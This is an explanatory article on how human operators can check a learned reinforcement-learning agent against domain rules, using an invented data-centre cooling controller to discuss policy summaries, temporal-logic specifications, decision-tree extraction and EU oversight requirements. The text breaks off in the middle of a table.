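# Checking a learned agent against domain rules: what explanations let human operators confirm

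## What operators are asked to confirm

Explainable reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make the behaviour of learned agents understandable to people. An agent is a program that acts repeatedly on its surroundings, such as a game, a robot or a building's cooling plant, and has learned by trial and error which action to take. Nobody writes its decision rules, and they can't be read from the finished program. The plant's operators do have written rules, such as a maximum pressure, a minimum distance, or a temperature above which the cooling must stay on. One proposal is to extract a short description of what the agent does, as rules, a tree, a graph or plain text, and have a person who knows the field compare it with the rules the agent should obey. The value of that person's approval depends on both the description and the person.

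### How a learned agent decides

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) gives the standard form of the problem, a Markov decision process, written ⟨S, A, R, p⟩. S is the set of states, where a state is the information the agent has at one moment. A is the set of actions it can take. R is the reward function, which assigns a number to each pair of state and action, and p gives the probability of each possible next state. At every time step, the agent receives a state, takes an action, moves to a new state and collects a reward. Training pushes it towards the largest possible return, the total reward over time. It learns a policy π, a function that maps each state to an action. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards from one run.

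Consider a data centre with 36 racks of servers, in which an agent controls the cooling. The data centre is invented, and so are all its numbers. Every five minutes the agent receives 40 readings: the temperature of each rack, the outside temperature, the servers' electrical load, the current cooling level and the hour of the day. It has three actions, which are to lower the cooling, hold it or raise it. The reward falls with every unit of electricity the cooling uses, and falls further for every rack that is too hot. The operators also have a domain rule, a requirement from their own field that the agent's behaviour must meet: the agent must not lower cooling while any rack is above 27 °C. Written over states, the rule is

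for every state s: if the hottest rack in s is above 27 °C, then π(s) ≠ lower.

Training on the reward does not guarantee that the agent follows the rule. An agent that maximises return will accept the penalty for a hot rack when the savings are larger. Many agents estimate a Q function, where Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s. Suppose one rack is at 28 °C while the other 35 are cool, and the agent's estimates are −40 for lowering the cooling and −42 for holding it. The agent lowers the cooling because that has the higher expected return, even though it breaks the rule.

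A reviewer checking a controller written by an engineer could look for the line of code that blocks the action above 27 °C, but a neural network has no such line. It computes an action from the 40 readings through layers of multiplications and additions, using numbers set during training. Even a small network for this job, with two inner layers of 256 units each, contains about 77,000 of these numbers. None of them represents "rack 12 is too hot", and changing one can shift the action in many states at once. Testing every state is impractical, because even with ten possible values for each reading there are 10⁴⁰ combinations. Watching the agent run covers only the states that occur, and in a well-run data centre very few of those include a hot rack.

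### One decision or the whole policy

An explanation of a learned agent can be local, accounting for one choice of action, or global, describing the whole policy. Saulières reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain an action, a sequence of interactions or a policy.

For the cooling agent, a local explanation might be that it lowered the cooling at 14:05 mainly because the outside temperature had dropped. It might also be a counterfactual, which states what would have had to be different for the action to change. For example, the agent would have held the cooling steady if the outside air had been three degrees warmer. Either explanation can help an operator understand what happened at 14:05, but neither can establish that the agent follows the rule, because the rule covers every state with a hot rack and the explanation covers only one state. A single case can show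 that the agent breaks the rule. If it lowered the cooling at 14:05 with a rack at 28 °C, the operator can see the violation without an explanation.

To confirm a rule, operators therefore need a policy summary, a short description of what the policy does across many states. A summary of the cooling agent might read, "lower when every rack is below 25 °C and outside air is below 15 °C; raise when any rack is above 27 °C; otherwise hold." One method in the survey builds a graph from recorded interactions and uses it to answer questions such as when the agent takes a given action. The operators have a question of this kind, since they want to know when the agent lowers the cooling. A summary short enough to read leaves things out, and a reader cannot tell what is missing from the summary alone.

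### Verification and validation

Engineers divide the checking of a system into verification and validation. Verification is checking whether the behaviour satisfies a stated rule, and validation is checking whether the stated rules, and the behaviour they allow, are what people want. The IEEE, the engineers' professional association, ties validation to intended use and users' needs in its software engineering standard. Other fields define the two slightly differently, and some engineers doubt that they are separate activities.

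For the cooling agent, verification means checking whether the policy lowers the cooling in any state where a rack is above 27 °C. This question has a definite answer, and a computer can in principle search for it without information about what a rack is. Validation means asking whether 27 °C is the right limit and whether an agent that keeps to it will keep the servers safe. No program can settle these questions from the rule alone, because the answers depend on what the operators are trying to protect.

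An operator who reads a policy summary usually does both jobs in one sitting. They compare the summary with the written rule, which is verification by eye, and they consider whether they would leave an agent that behaves like this in charge overnight. Their signature does not show which of the two judgements they are confirming.

### Three conditions for a sound approval

The operator judges the agent by reading a summary of its policy. That judgment is sound only if the written rule captures the intent behind it, the summary accurately describes the agent's policy, and the operator reads the summary correctly. Any one of these conditions can fail even when the other two are met.

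The servers can overheat even if the cooling agent never lowers the cooling while a rack is above 27 °C, the summary describes this accurately, and the operator understands it and correctly confirms compliance. If a fan fails in one rack and its temperature climbs past 35 °C, the agent can hold the cooling where it is without breaking the rule, which forbids lowering the cooling but does not require raising it. The agent can also lower the cooling one step when every rack is at 26.9 °C and the load is rising fast, because the limit does not yet apply. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies software safety, attributes nearly all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements rather than mistakes in carrying them out. Writing a rule in a formal language such as temporal logic makes its wording exact but does not add requirements that nobody thought of.

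Comparing a summary of the policy with a good rule does not help if the summary is false. Developers often produce the summary by training a surrogate, a simpler and readable model such as a decision tree, to imitate the policy on recorded states. Suppose the tree contains the line "if any rack is above 27 °C, hold or raise", and the policy does this when many racks are hot but lowers the cooling when only one rack, at the end of a row, is hot. Such states are rare in the records, so the tree can have high fidelity (the share of tested states in which it agrees with the policy) and still be wrong in the states the rule is about. The operator sees that the line agrees with the rule and approves an agent that breaks the rule.

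Making the tree larger may reduce the error. In an experiment on a Mario game that Saulières describes, deeper trees came closer to the performance of the network they imitated but became harder to interpret.

A summary can also describe an agent's actions correctly but give the wrong reasons for them. In the cooling records, cool racks coincide with night hours. A tree that splits on rack temperature may therefore agree with the policy in every recorded state, even though the policy responds to the hour of the day. This does no harm until the data centre takes on a customer whose heavy jobs heat the racks at 3 a.m. Faithfulness, the property of being true of the agent, therefore has a weaker and a stronger sense. A summary is faithful in the weaker sense if it gets the behaviour right, and in the stronger sense if it also gets right what the behaviour depends on.

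The last way to go wrong is for the operator to misread the summary, even though the rule is good and the summary is accurate and shows the violation. Suppose the summary contains the line "lower when the mean rack temperature is below 25 °C". The operator reads this as meaning that every rack is below 25 °C, which is comfortably inside the limit. But 35 racks at 24 °C and one at 30 °C have a mean of about 24.2 °C, so the agent will lower the cooling in that state, and the operator has approved it. This mistake is plausible, since people in experiments have often approved sets of rules that allow failure.

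Words can cause the same trouble as arithmetic. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) argue that a person's ability to understand an explanation depends crucially on their mental state, and that the person and the system need a shared vocabulary. They compare this to a physician, who explains a diagnosis differently to a patient than to colleagues. In the data centre, "cooling level" might mean fan speed to the developer who labelled the readings and the flow of chilled water to the operator. Both would find the same summary clear but take it to mean different things.

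Operators can notice some of these failures more easily than others. Someone who has run a cooling plant for ten years may well spot that a rule lacks a duty to raise the cooling. But that person cannot detect an unfaithful summary just by reading it, because the same words can be true of one policy and false of another. Somebody has to compare the summary with the policy itself. People who misread a line usually do not notice their mistake, so their confidence is poor evidence that they understood.

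The conditions also matter when the operator says no. A false summary can show a fault the agent does not have, and a careless reader can find a violation where there is none. The data centre then goes without a sound controller, or the developers spend weeks repairing one that already worked.

### Who does the checking

"The operator" refers to several people with different access and powers, though in a small company one person may fill more than one role.

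| Person | What they can examine | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The policy, the training data, a simulator | Whether the summary is faithful, and whether the agent is ready to hand over |
| Domain expert, such as a cooling engineer | The rules, the summary, past incidents at the plant | Whether the rules are the right ones, and whether the behaviour in the summary is acceptable |
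| Operator on duty | Live readings, the agent's current action, perhaps a local explanation | Whether to let the agent continue, override it or stop it |
| Auditor | The records the others have kept, and whatever tests the contract or the law allows | Whether the evidence supports the claim that the agent meets its rules |

The developer can test a summary against the policy but may not know that a failed fan needs more cooling within minutes. The cooling engineer knows this but has to trust that the summary matches the policy. If only one of them gives approval, part of the argument goes unexamined, which is a reason to record who established each condition and how. The operator on duty has no time to study a whole policy while a rack alarm is sounding, so they rely on a judgement others made weeks earlier, even though the agent may have been retrained since.

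### Human oversight in EU law

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (official text, European Commission) requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I.

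Article 14 does not prescribe a test of whether an overseer has actually understood. It also requires the provider (the company that supplies the system) to identify oversight measures, even those that the deployer (the organisation that uses it) is to carry out. The legal study *Automation bias in the AI Act* concludes that this focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias. In the data centre, context would include the night shift, the number of alarms and how long the agent has run without trouble.

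It is unclear whether the cooling agent would count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classes a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk and one that optimises a network as not high-risk, but its examples do not include cooling control. The amended wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems used solely for aspects of performance optimisation unrelated to safety, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that only lowers the electricity bill, and operates behind an independent safety cut-out, has a fair case for exclusion, but that case is much weaker if the agent is the only thing that keeps the racks from overheating.

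Even a high-risk classification would not automatically bring in an outside auditor. According to the European Union regulation, biometric systems are currently the only Annex III uses for which independent assessment bodies are designated. An independent check of a cooling agent would more likely come from a customer, an insurer or the data centre's owner, who would also have to decide what evidence to ask for.

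## Writing domain rules that can be checked

A cooling engineer might state the requirement as "Don't turn the cooling down while anything's hot, and get it back under control quickly." A colleague would understand this, but nobody can check a policy against it until someone defines "anything", "hot", "turn down" and "quickly" in terms of the agent's 40 readings and three actions.

"Anything" could mean the hottest rack or the average of a row. "Turn down" could mean the agent's command or the flow of chilled water, which lags behind the command. "Quickly" needs a number of minutes and a starting point. Computer scientists build rules from atomic propositions, which *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) describes as the simplest true-or-false observations of a system's state. For the cooling agent, one such proposition is *hot*, which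 is true when the highest of the 36 rack readings is above 27 °C.

A rule that uses *hot* tests sensor readings, which can be wrong. If the sensor on rack 12 sticks at 22 °C, the rack can overheat while *hot* stays false and the agent obeys the rule. In *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?*, Leveson (2020) considers this kind of mismatch between a process's actual state and the controller's model of it to be the most common cause of accidents that begin with an unsafe control action.

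### Four forms of rule

| Form | Example for the cooling agent | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on one state and one action | With any rack above 27 °C, the agent does not lower the cooling | The expert can name an action that is wrong in a given state |
| Temporal rule | A rack that goes above 27 °C is back at or below 27 °C within 10 minutes | Order or timing matters |
| Metamorphic relation | If a rack is hotter and nothing else differs, the agent does not choose less cooling | The expert knows which way the action should move, but not which action is right |
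| Labelled runs | Twelve simulated nights, each marked acceptable or unacceptable | The expert recognises bad behaviour but cannot put the rule into words |

A condition on one state and one action is the simplest kind of rule to check because it doesn't depend on what came before or after. For the same reason, it cannot express a deadline.

Metamorphic relations come from software testing. A tester normally needs to know the correct output for each input, and for a learned policy often nobody does. The best action with the racks at 24 °C and the load rising may be a matter of opinion. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing policies, gives the general form of a metamorphic relation for a program P and two inputs x and y:

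for all x and y: if rᵢ(x, y), then rₒ(P(x), P(y)).

Here rᵢ is a relation between the inputs and rₒ is a relation between the outputs. For the cooling agent, rᵢ could be "y has the same readings as x, except that at least one rack is hotter and none is cooler". With the actions in the order lower, hold, raise, rₒ would be "the action in y is the same as the action in x or closer to raise". Suppose the agent raises the cooling when rack 12 is at 26 °C but holds it when rack 12 is at 28 °C and all other readings are the same. The agent has then broken the relation, and finding this out doesn't require knowing the right action in either state.

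Satisfying such a relation is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. An agent that lowers the cooling in every state satisfies this relation, so the operators still need the condition about hot racks.

A metamorphic relation can also test what a policy depends on. Changing the hour from 14:00 to 03:00, and no other reading, would reveal an agent that responds to the time instead of the temperatures. The engineer has to decide whether that response is wrong. If the load jumps every morning at eight, an agent is right to start cooling at a quarter to eight, but it would fail a test that allowed the hour no effect. LEGIBLE, the tool in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025), uses metamorphic relations to extend rules learned from a policy to similar situations.

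### Safety and liveness

A safety rule states that something bad never happens, and a liveness rule states that something good eventually happens. In an example from Manganaris and colleagues, an office robot must never enter the conference room while it is occupied (a safety rule) and must visit the break room at least once (a liveness rule).

Operators need both safety and liveness rules because an agent can satisfy many safety rules by doing nothing. A cooling agent that always holds its current setting will never lower the cooling at the wrong moment, but its racks may overheat. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, studied such rules with a capture-the-flag game in which the blue team has to avoid the red team (safety) and also bring a flag home (liveness). A blue team that never leaves its base may stay safe, but it cannot win because it never captures a flag.

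The two kinds of rule also differ in whether a log can prove a violation. If the agent lowers the cooling at 14:05 while a rack is hot, the log for 14:05 proves the violation. But no log can prove a violation of "a hot rack eventually cools", because the rack might cool after the log ends. Adding a deadline such as "within 10 minutes" solves this, because anyone can see at minute 10 whether the agent has failed. The deadline technically turns the requirement into a safety rule, since a finite log can now prove a violation.

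### The cooling rule in signal temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". Signal temporal logic (STL) extends LTL to measured quantities and time limits. Its basic statements compare a number with a threshold. Its two most common operators are G ("globally"), which means that a statement holds at every moment, and F ("finally"), which means that it holds at some moment. An interval after the operator gives the time range in minutes, so F[0,10] means "at some moment in the next 10 minutes".

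Let T be the temperature of the hottest rack, and let u be the agent's change to the cooling level: −1 for lower, 0 for hold and 1 for raise. The engineer's sentence becomes

G( T > 27 → ( u ≥ 0 ∧ F[0,10] (T ≤ 27) ) ).

The arrow means "if, then" and ∧ means "and". The formula means that at every moment of the run, if the hottest rack is above 27 °C, the agent does not lower the cooling and the hottest rack returns to 27 °C or below within 10 minutes.

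Unlike the original rule, this one lets the agent hold the cooling steady while a rack is hot only if the temperature comes back down in time. It still does not apply to racks that are just under the limit while the load is rising fast.

STL also has a robustness value, a number for how far a run is from breaking a rule or from satisfying it. For T ≤ 27 at one moment, the robustness is 27 − T. The operator F takes the largest value in its window, because one good moment is enough, and G takes the smallest, because one bad moment spoils it. Suppose the agent's readings over the 10 minutes are 29, 28 and 26.5 °C:

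- at minute 0, 27 − 29 = −2
- at minute 5, 27 − 28 = −1
- at minute 10, 27 − 26.5 = 0.5

The "finally" part therefore has a robustness of 0.5, which means the run satisfies it by 0.5 degrees. If the last reading had been 27.4 °C, the robustness would have been −0.4, a violation by 0.4 degrees. The original readings would give −2 if G[0,10] replaced F[0,10].

The half degree measures the temperature margin but ignores how quickly the rack recovers. A run with readings of 29, 26.5 and 26.5 °C also scores 0.5, although the rack recovers in half the time. Robustness is also awkward when a rule mixes units. An "and" takes the smaller of its two values, so whenever the agent holds the cooling steady while the rack is hot, u ≥ 0 contributes 0 and the rule can score no higher than that, however cool the rack becomes. It is simpler to treat the action part as true or false and keep the number for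 the temperature.

### Rules about actions and rules about outcomes

The formula joins two requirements that need different evidence, because "Do not lower the cooling while a rack is hot" is about what the agent does and "Be back at 27 °C within 10 minutes" is about what happens in the room afterwards.

An operator can check the action rule against each line of the earlier policy summary. The only line that lowers the cooling requires every rack to be below 25 °C, so it never applies when a rack is above 27 °C. If the summary is faithful, the agent obeys the rule.

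The same operator cannot confirm the outcome rule from the summary. The agent raises the cooling when a rack reaches 29 °C, but whether the rack is back at 27 °C in 10 minutes depends on the chillers, the load and the outside air. Under the same policy, racks might recover in six minutes in one data centre and fifteen in another. In the notation of the Markov decision process, the action rule concerns only the policy π, while the outcome rule also concerns p, the probabilities of the next state, which a summary of the policy does not include.

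*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same division for a real cooling agent. It distinguishes action constraints, such as a limit of 42 on a chiller's temperature setpoint, from observation constraints, such as a limit of 45 on a temperature sensor. The agent is certain to meet action constraints because the software never lets it recommend a forbidden setpoint. Observation constraints may be impossible to guarantee, partly because the weather is random. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports energy savings of 9% and 13% in live experiments at two facilities. In those experiments, the agent relied on predictions to meet the observation constraints and returned control to the existing control sequence when it had no safe action.

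An outcome rule may be impossible to satisfy. If a fan has failed, a rack might stay above 27 °C even at full cooling, and then every policy breaks the rule. The operators would have to decide what they want in that case, perhaps full cooling and an alarm.

Checking some rules about actions also requires knowledge of the environment. For example, the rule "Do not raise the cooling within 10 minutes of lowering it" mentions only actions, but whether the agent breaks it depends on which states follow one another.

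Engineers can avoid this difficulty by turning the outcome rule into an action rule. The cooling engineer might calculate that, at any load the data centre allows, raising the cooling as soon as a rack reaches 26 °C keeps every rack below 27 °C. Operators can then look for "raise at 26 °C" in the summary. The rule still depends on knowledge about the room, but that knowledge is now in the engineer's calculation. Somebody has to check the calculation, and it may stop being true when the data centre installs denser servers.

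### Mistakes in writing a rule

Even people trained in temporal logic often write formulas that do not mean what they intended. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began their study after a robotics talk in which the speaker explained linear temporal logic (LTL) incorrectly and neither he nor the audience noticed. They ran four surveys over two years, three with students on an applied logic course and one with 29 researchers, mostly in formal methods. They used the first survey to find good questions. In the other three, people translated short formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether a given run satisfied a formula.

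| Group | Wrong answers, formula to English | Wrong answers, English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Writing formulas was harder than reading them in every group. In the 2021 student group, 18 of the wrong formulas matched a different but reasonable reading of the English, so not every error came from confusion about the logic. For example, some students took "Blue will turn on" to require that the blue light is off at the start. An engineer's sentence to a developer can be ambiguous in the same way.

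The most common mistake in writing was to leave out "always". In the cooling rule, this would mean dropping the outer G:

T > 27 → ( u ≥ 0 ∧ F[0,10] (T ≤ 27) ).

Without the G, the formula applies only to the first moment of the run. If the racks are cool when the recording starts, the agent satisfies the formula whatever it does for the rest of the night. A checking tool would report a pass, and nothing in the result would look odd.

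Another mistake was to read "eventually" as requiring more than it does. When asked for a formula in which a red light is on in exactly one state, two formal methods researchers and 15 students wrote one that means "at some point the light is on, and after that it is never on again". That formula also allows the light to be on in earlier states. It is easy to make a similar mistake with the cooling rule. A rack whose temperature cycles through 29, 28 and 26.5 °C all night satisfies the rule, because each hot spell ends within 10 minutes. An engineer who wants the rack to stay cool has to include that in the rule, for instance by writing F[0,10] G[0,30] (T ≤ 27), which requires half an hour at or below 27 °C to begin within the 10 minutes.

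The researchers' figure for writing is based on only 58 answers, and nobody in the study was working with a real system. A tool that shows runs that satisfy or break the formula might have caught some of the errors. It would not catch all of them because, as Greenman and colleagues point out, the formula and the system can be wrong in the same way, which leaves the tool no counterexample to show.

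Even when a rule is translated correctly, the engineer may have asked for the wrong thing. Leveson blames unsafe requirements for software-related accidents because, of the hundreds she has seen over 40 years, none came from a faulty implementation of requirements that were correct, complete and safe. This is one expert's experience, not a random sample, and "complete" is a demanding standard, since after almost any accident someone can name a requirement that would have prevented it. Her experience is also mostly with software that engineers wrote to a specification, so operators of a trained agent have to check the agent as well as the requirement.

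She gives the example of the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial reference software, which was safe in that rocket but caused an explosion when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5. Similarly, a 10-minute limit that suits the cooling plant in one data centre could be too long in another with denser racks, so the same formula may be unsafe there.

Leveson and Thomas (2023), in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, add that a formal language can make flawed requirements harder to find, because specialists from other fields cannot review them. The cooling engineer, for example, may not know STL. A sensible precaution is to keep the engineer's sentence next to the formula, with a few runs the formula accepts and a few it rejects, so that the engineer can point out any that are misclassified.

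### Learning a rule from labelled runs

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, have a computer write the formula, so the person only has to say whether particular runs are acceptable. Earlier methods often also required the person to judge whether a proposed formula was exactly right and to construct a counterexample if it was not, which is too much to ask of most cooling engineers.

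The program writes its formulas in LTL for finite runs. It starts with about ten labelled runs and lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with all the labels. It takes one of the smallest as its current guess, picks a rival from the list, and searches for a run that one of the two accepts and the other rejects. The person labels that run, and the program deletes every formula that disagrees with the label. If no such run exists, the two formulas mean the same thing, and the program discards the rival without asking for a label. It stops when it can find no run that separates its guess from any remaining formula.

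For the cooling agent, the guess might be "whenever a rack is hot, it eventually cools", and the rival guess might be the same rule plus "and the agent does not lower the cooling while the rack is hot". The program would show the engineer a run in which a rack is hot, the agent lowers the cooling, and the rack cools anyway. If the engineer rejects the run, the program discards the first guess. Unlike a blank page, such a run can also show the engineer a case they had never considered.

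Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target rules, 16 of them in small simulated worlds such as a taxi and an office. When the program compared its guess with every rival, it found the right rule in all 180 runs. It needed an average of 16.2 labels, including the initial ones, for the rules without a simulated world and 12.5 for those with one. A shortcut that compared only three rivals at a time was less reliable. In the simulated worlds, it found the right rule in 40 to 64 of 80 runs, depending on the order of the rivals.

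The person can also give hints, such as "something required is missing". Correct hints reduced the number of labels needed by up to 16%. Wrong hints did no harm when the program used them only to decide which rival formulas to try first. When it used them to rule formulas out, its success rate fell to between 54% and 74%.

In these experiments, a program that knew the target rule supplied every label without error. Roy and Huang leave human users and wrong labels to future work. A single wrong label permanently eliminates the correct formula. If an engineer has an independent 1 in 20 chance of mislabeling each run, the chance of getting all 16 labels right is 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%.

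The method also assumes that someone knows roughly how long the formula is. A formula's size is the number of operators and propositions in it, and in the experiments the program searched up to one unit beyond the target's size. The largest targets had size 7, the same as the cooling rule without its deadline. Adding the 10-minute deadline, written out in the agent's five-minute steps, brings the rule to size 10. The search grows quickly with size, and at a limit of 9 it already took about 70 seconds and 3.4 GB of memory.

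When the runs come from a simulator, the program can only distinguish rules that differ on runs the simulator can produce. In the taxi world, it treated "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver" as the same rule, because a taxi cannot deliver someone it has not picked up. Similarly, if fans never fail in a data centre simulator, the program would have no run to show the engineer that distinguishes a rule covering failed fans from one that ignores them.

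## Extracting a readable summary from the agent

Once the engineer has settled on the rule about hot racks, the developer must produce a policy summary to compare with it. The main methods start from a record of states and the actions the policy took in them.

When checking an agent against a domain rule, it matters which of these states the summary leaves out. Suppose the cooling agent has the fault described earlier and lowers the cooling when rack 36, at the end of a row, is the only hot rack. A month of five-minute steps gives 8,640 records. Suppose at least one rack is hot in 60 of them, and rack 36 is the only hot rack in 6. A summary with the line "if any rack is hot, hold or raise" is wrong about only those 6 records, so its fidelity can be above 99.9%.

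### Decision trees

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the readings, such as whether the outside air is below 15 °C, that ends in an action. The tests and actions are called nodes, and the action nodes are called leaves. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method for training such a tree to imitate a neural network. VIPER needs the trained policy, its Q function and a simulator in which both the network and the tree can run.

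The obvious way to build the tree is to train it on records of the network at work. The trouble starts when the tree takes control. A good network rarely lets several racks get hot, so its records contain few such states. The tree makes a small mistake, the racks warm up, and it now faces states for which it had no examples. VIPER avoids this by having the network relabel the states the tree gets into, a procedure it takes from an older algorithm, DAGGER:

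1. Run the network in the simulator and record each state with the network's action.
2. Train a tree on the records.
3. Run the tree in the simulator, and label every state it reaches with the action the network would have taken there.
4. Add these to the records, train a new tree on all of them, and go back to step 3.

For the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds with 10 runs in each.

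DAGGER treats every disagreement with the network as equally bad, although a wrong action can be harmless in one state and lose the game in another. VIPER therefore gives each state s a weight,

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the expected return if the network stays in control and minₐ Q(s, a) is the expected return after the worst available action. Before training each tree, VIPER draws a new training set at random from the records, and a record's chance of selection is proportional to its weight.

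Bastani and colleagues use a corridor to show why fidelity, or agreement with the best policy, is a poor target on its own. With their formula set to 30 steps, a side room just before the left end holds 30 points, and the right end holds a prize smaller by less than one point. The best policy is to go left and turn into the side room. Always going left matches it at every step but one, and so scores higher on fidelity than always going right, but it misses the room and earns nothing. Always going right earns more than 29 points, even though it disagrees with the best policy almost everywhere.

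However, weighting by reward can hide a fault from someone checking a domain rule. In the earlier example with one hot rack, the agent's estimates were −40 for lowering the cooling and −42 for holding it. If the estimate for raising it is −43, the state has a weight of 3. With ten hot racks, the estimates might range from −60 for raising to −100 for lowering, a weight of 40. The 6 records of the fault make up 10% of the 60 records with a hot rack. If the other 54 each have a weight of 40, the fault's share of the total weight is 18 in 2,178, or less than 1%. The training program is then unlikely to use a branch on it. A developer could give extra weight to the states the rule covers, but Bastani and colleagues did not test that.

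Every round produces a tree, and VIPER selects the one that does best in cross-validation, a test on data kept out of training. Bastani and colleagues prove a limit on how much return an imitator can lose, but the proof requires a convex loss function (roughly, one with a single low point that training can find). Decision trees don't meet this requirement, so the evidence for them comes from experiments.

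| Task | Nodes in the tree | Leaves | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 16 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 385 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,879 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The rewards in the first three rows are the highest possible. Anyone can read a tree with two leaves, but few people would compare 385 leaves with a rule, and nobody would read 4,879. In Atari Pong, a tree with 31 nodes was enough to draw with the opponent and one with 127 nodes scored 20 points out of 21, but getting the 21st point took 769 nodes. DAGGER without the weights needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score.

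Even a small tree can be hard to compare with a rule if it tests the wrong quantities. VIPER's trees test one reading at a time, so a tree on the raw readings needs 36 tests in a row, one for each rack, to establish that no rack is above 27 °C. A tree of readable size will test a few racks whose temperatures usually rise and fall with the others and leave out the rest, possibly including rack 36. The developer can avoid this by adding the temperature of the hottest rack as a 41st input.

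Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that could replace the network and whose behavior a computer could verify. Using a linear approximation of the physics, they proved that their cart-pole tree keeps the pole up for the first ten steps. Their 31-node tree for simplified Pong played perfectly in test runs, but an automatic check showed that it could lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. The researchers added a node with a safer action for that case, then proved that the repaired tree never loses, provided the ball's vertical speed stays above a minimum.

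The tree and the network both had perfect scores, but the tree lost in a case where the network did not. The network may have had other faults. Because the two can behave differently, a proof about the tree applies to the plant only if the tree runs the plant, not if the network stays in control and the tree serves as its summary.

### A set of rules for each action

Operators who care about one action do not need a complete tree. In *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation*, McCarthy, Nair and colleagues (2022) fitted separate rules to each of an agent's actions. The agent had to reach a goal on a five-by-five grid without stepping into lava. It learned from an image of the whole grid. To fit the rules, the researchers recorded only the three-by-two patch of squares in front of the agent, marking each square as lava, wall, goal or empty. They did this over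 1,500 test runs, 500 for each of three training runs.

A program then searched for rules that predict the action, balancing accuracy against simplicity. The rules have a fixed form, in which any one of several conditions is enough and each condition may combine several facts. The example in the paper is

(forward = lava) ∨ (forward = wall ∧ left = empty) → turn.

The agent turns if lava is ahead, or if a wall is ahead and the square on the left is empty. This kind of rule set can only separate two classes, so the program first predicted whether the agent would go forward or turn, and then whether any turn would be left or right. For the cooling rule, the first stage could separate "lower" from the other two actions, so the operators would not need the second stage.

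The rules for turning had an accuracy of 80% and an F1 score of 62%. For turning right the figures were 84% and 83%. F1 combines precision P, the share of predicted turns that were real, with recall R, the share of real turns that the rules predicted:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

When an action is rare, a rule set can be accurate without ever predicting it. If the cooling agent lowers the cooling in 5% of steps, a rule set that never predicts "lower" is 95% accurate but has a recall of 0 for that action. F1 reveals this failure because it doesn't count correct predictions that the action won't occur. For a rule that forbids an action in certain states, the developer should report recall for that action, since every missed case could be a violation.

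McCarthy and colleagues also report how often the agent agreed with each extracted rule. With lava ahead, it turned 99% of the time. With a wall ahead, it turned only 58% of the time and moved forward into the wall the other 42%. In some test runs, the agent got stuck until time ran out. Every step counts toward these percentages, so a few such runs may account for much of the 42%.

The paper describes turning away from lava and walls as behaviour the agent should always show, which makes the extracted rules look like domain rules. But in the 1% of lava-ahead cases that break the rule, the agent steps into the lava, which ends the run. An operator who reads only "if lava is ahead, turn" would approve the agent. Operators can tell from the agreement figure that exceptions exist, but not where they occur. The developer can find them by retrieving every record that contradicts the rule, and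 operators should ask for those records along with the rules.

In the cooling example, the rule "if any rack is hot, do not lower" would have 90% agreement (54 out of 60). Whether the program can find a better rule depends on the features the developer provides. If the only feature about heat is whether any rack is hot, no rule can single out the states in which rack 36 is the only hot rack. The lava agent's rules have the same limitation. The network used the whole grid, but a goal outside the small patch cannot appear in any rule, even if it strongly influenced the agent's turn.

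### Answers in the operators' own terms

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that answers questions about a robot's policy, such as "When will you do X?" They applied it to both hand-written controllers and controllers trained by reinforcement learning, and intended it to help non-experts diagnose faults.

Someone who knows the domain first writes predicates, true-or-false statements like the atomic propositions in a formal rule, each with a phrase in plain language. For the cooling agent, three predicates might be:

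- H: a rack is hot
- C: the outside air is cold
- R: the load is rising

To answer "When will you lower the cooling?", the program collects the states in which the policy does so and replaces each one with its truth values for H, C and R. It then looks for the shortest logical expression that covers these combinations and leaves out the others. Suppose the agent lowers the cooling in two combinations:

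(¬H ∧ C ∧ R) ∨ (¬H ∧ C ∧ ¬R).

Here ¬ means "not". The two expressions differ only in R, so the load makes no difference, and the program can merge them into ¬H ∧ C. It then puts the phrases into a template to produce the answer, "I lower the cooling when no rack is hot and the outside air is cold." If H uses the same 27 °C threshold as the domain rule, an operator can quickly compare the answer with the rule.

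This approach becomes less practical as the number of predicates grows. With n predicates, there are 2ⁿ combinations of truth values and 3ⁿ possible conditions, because a condition can require each predicate to be true, require it to be false or leave it out.

| Predicates | Combinations of truth values | Possible conditions |
|---|---|---|
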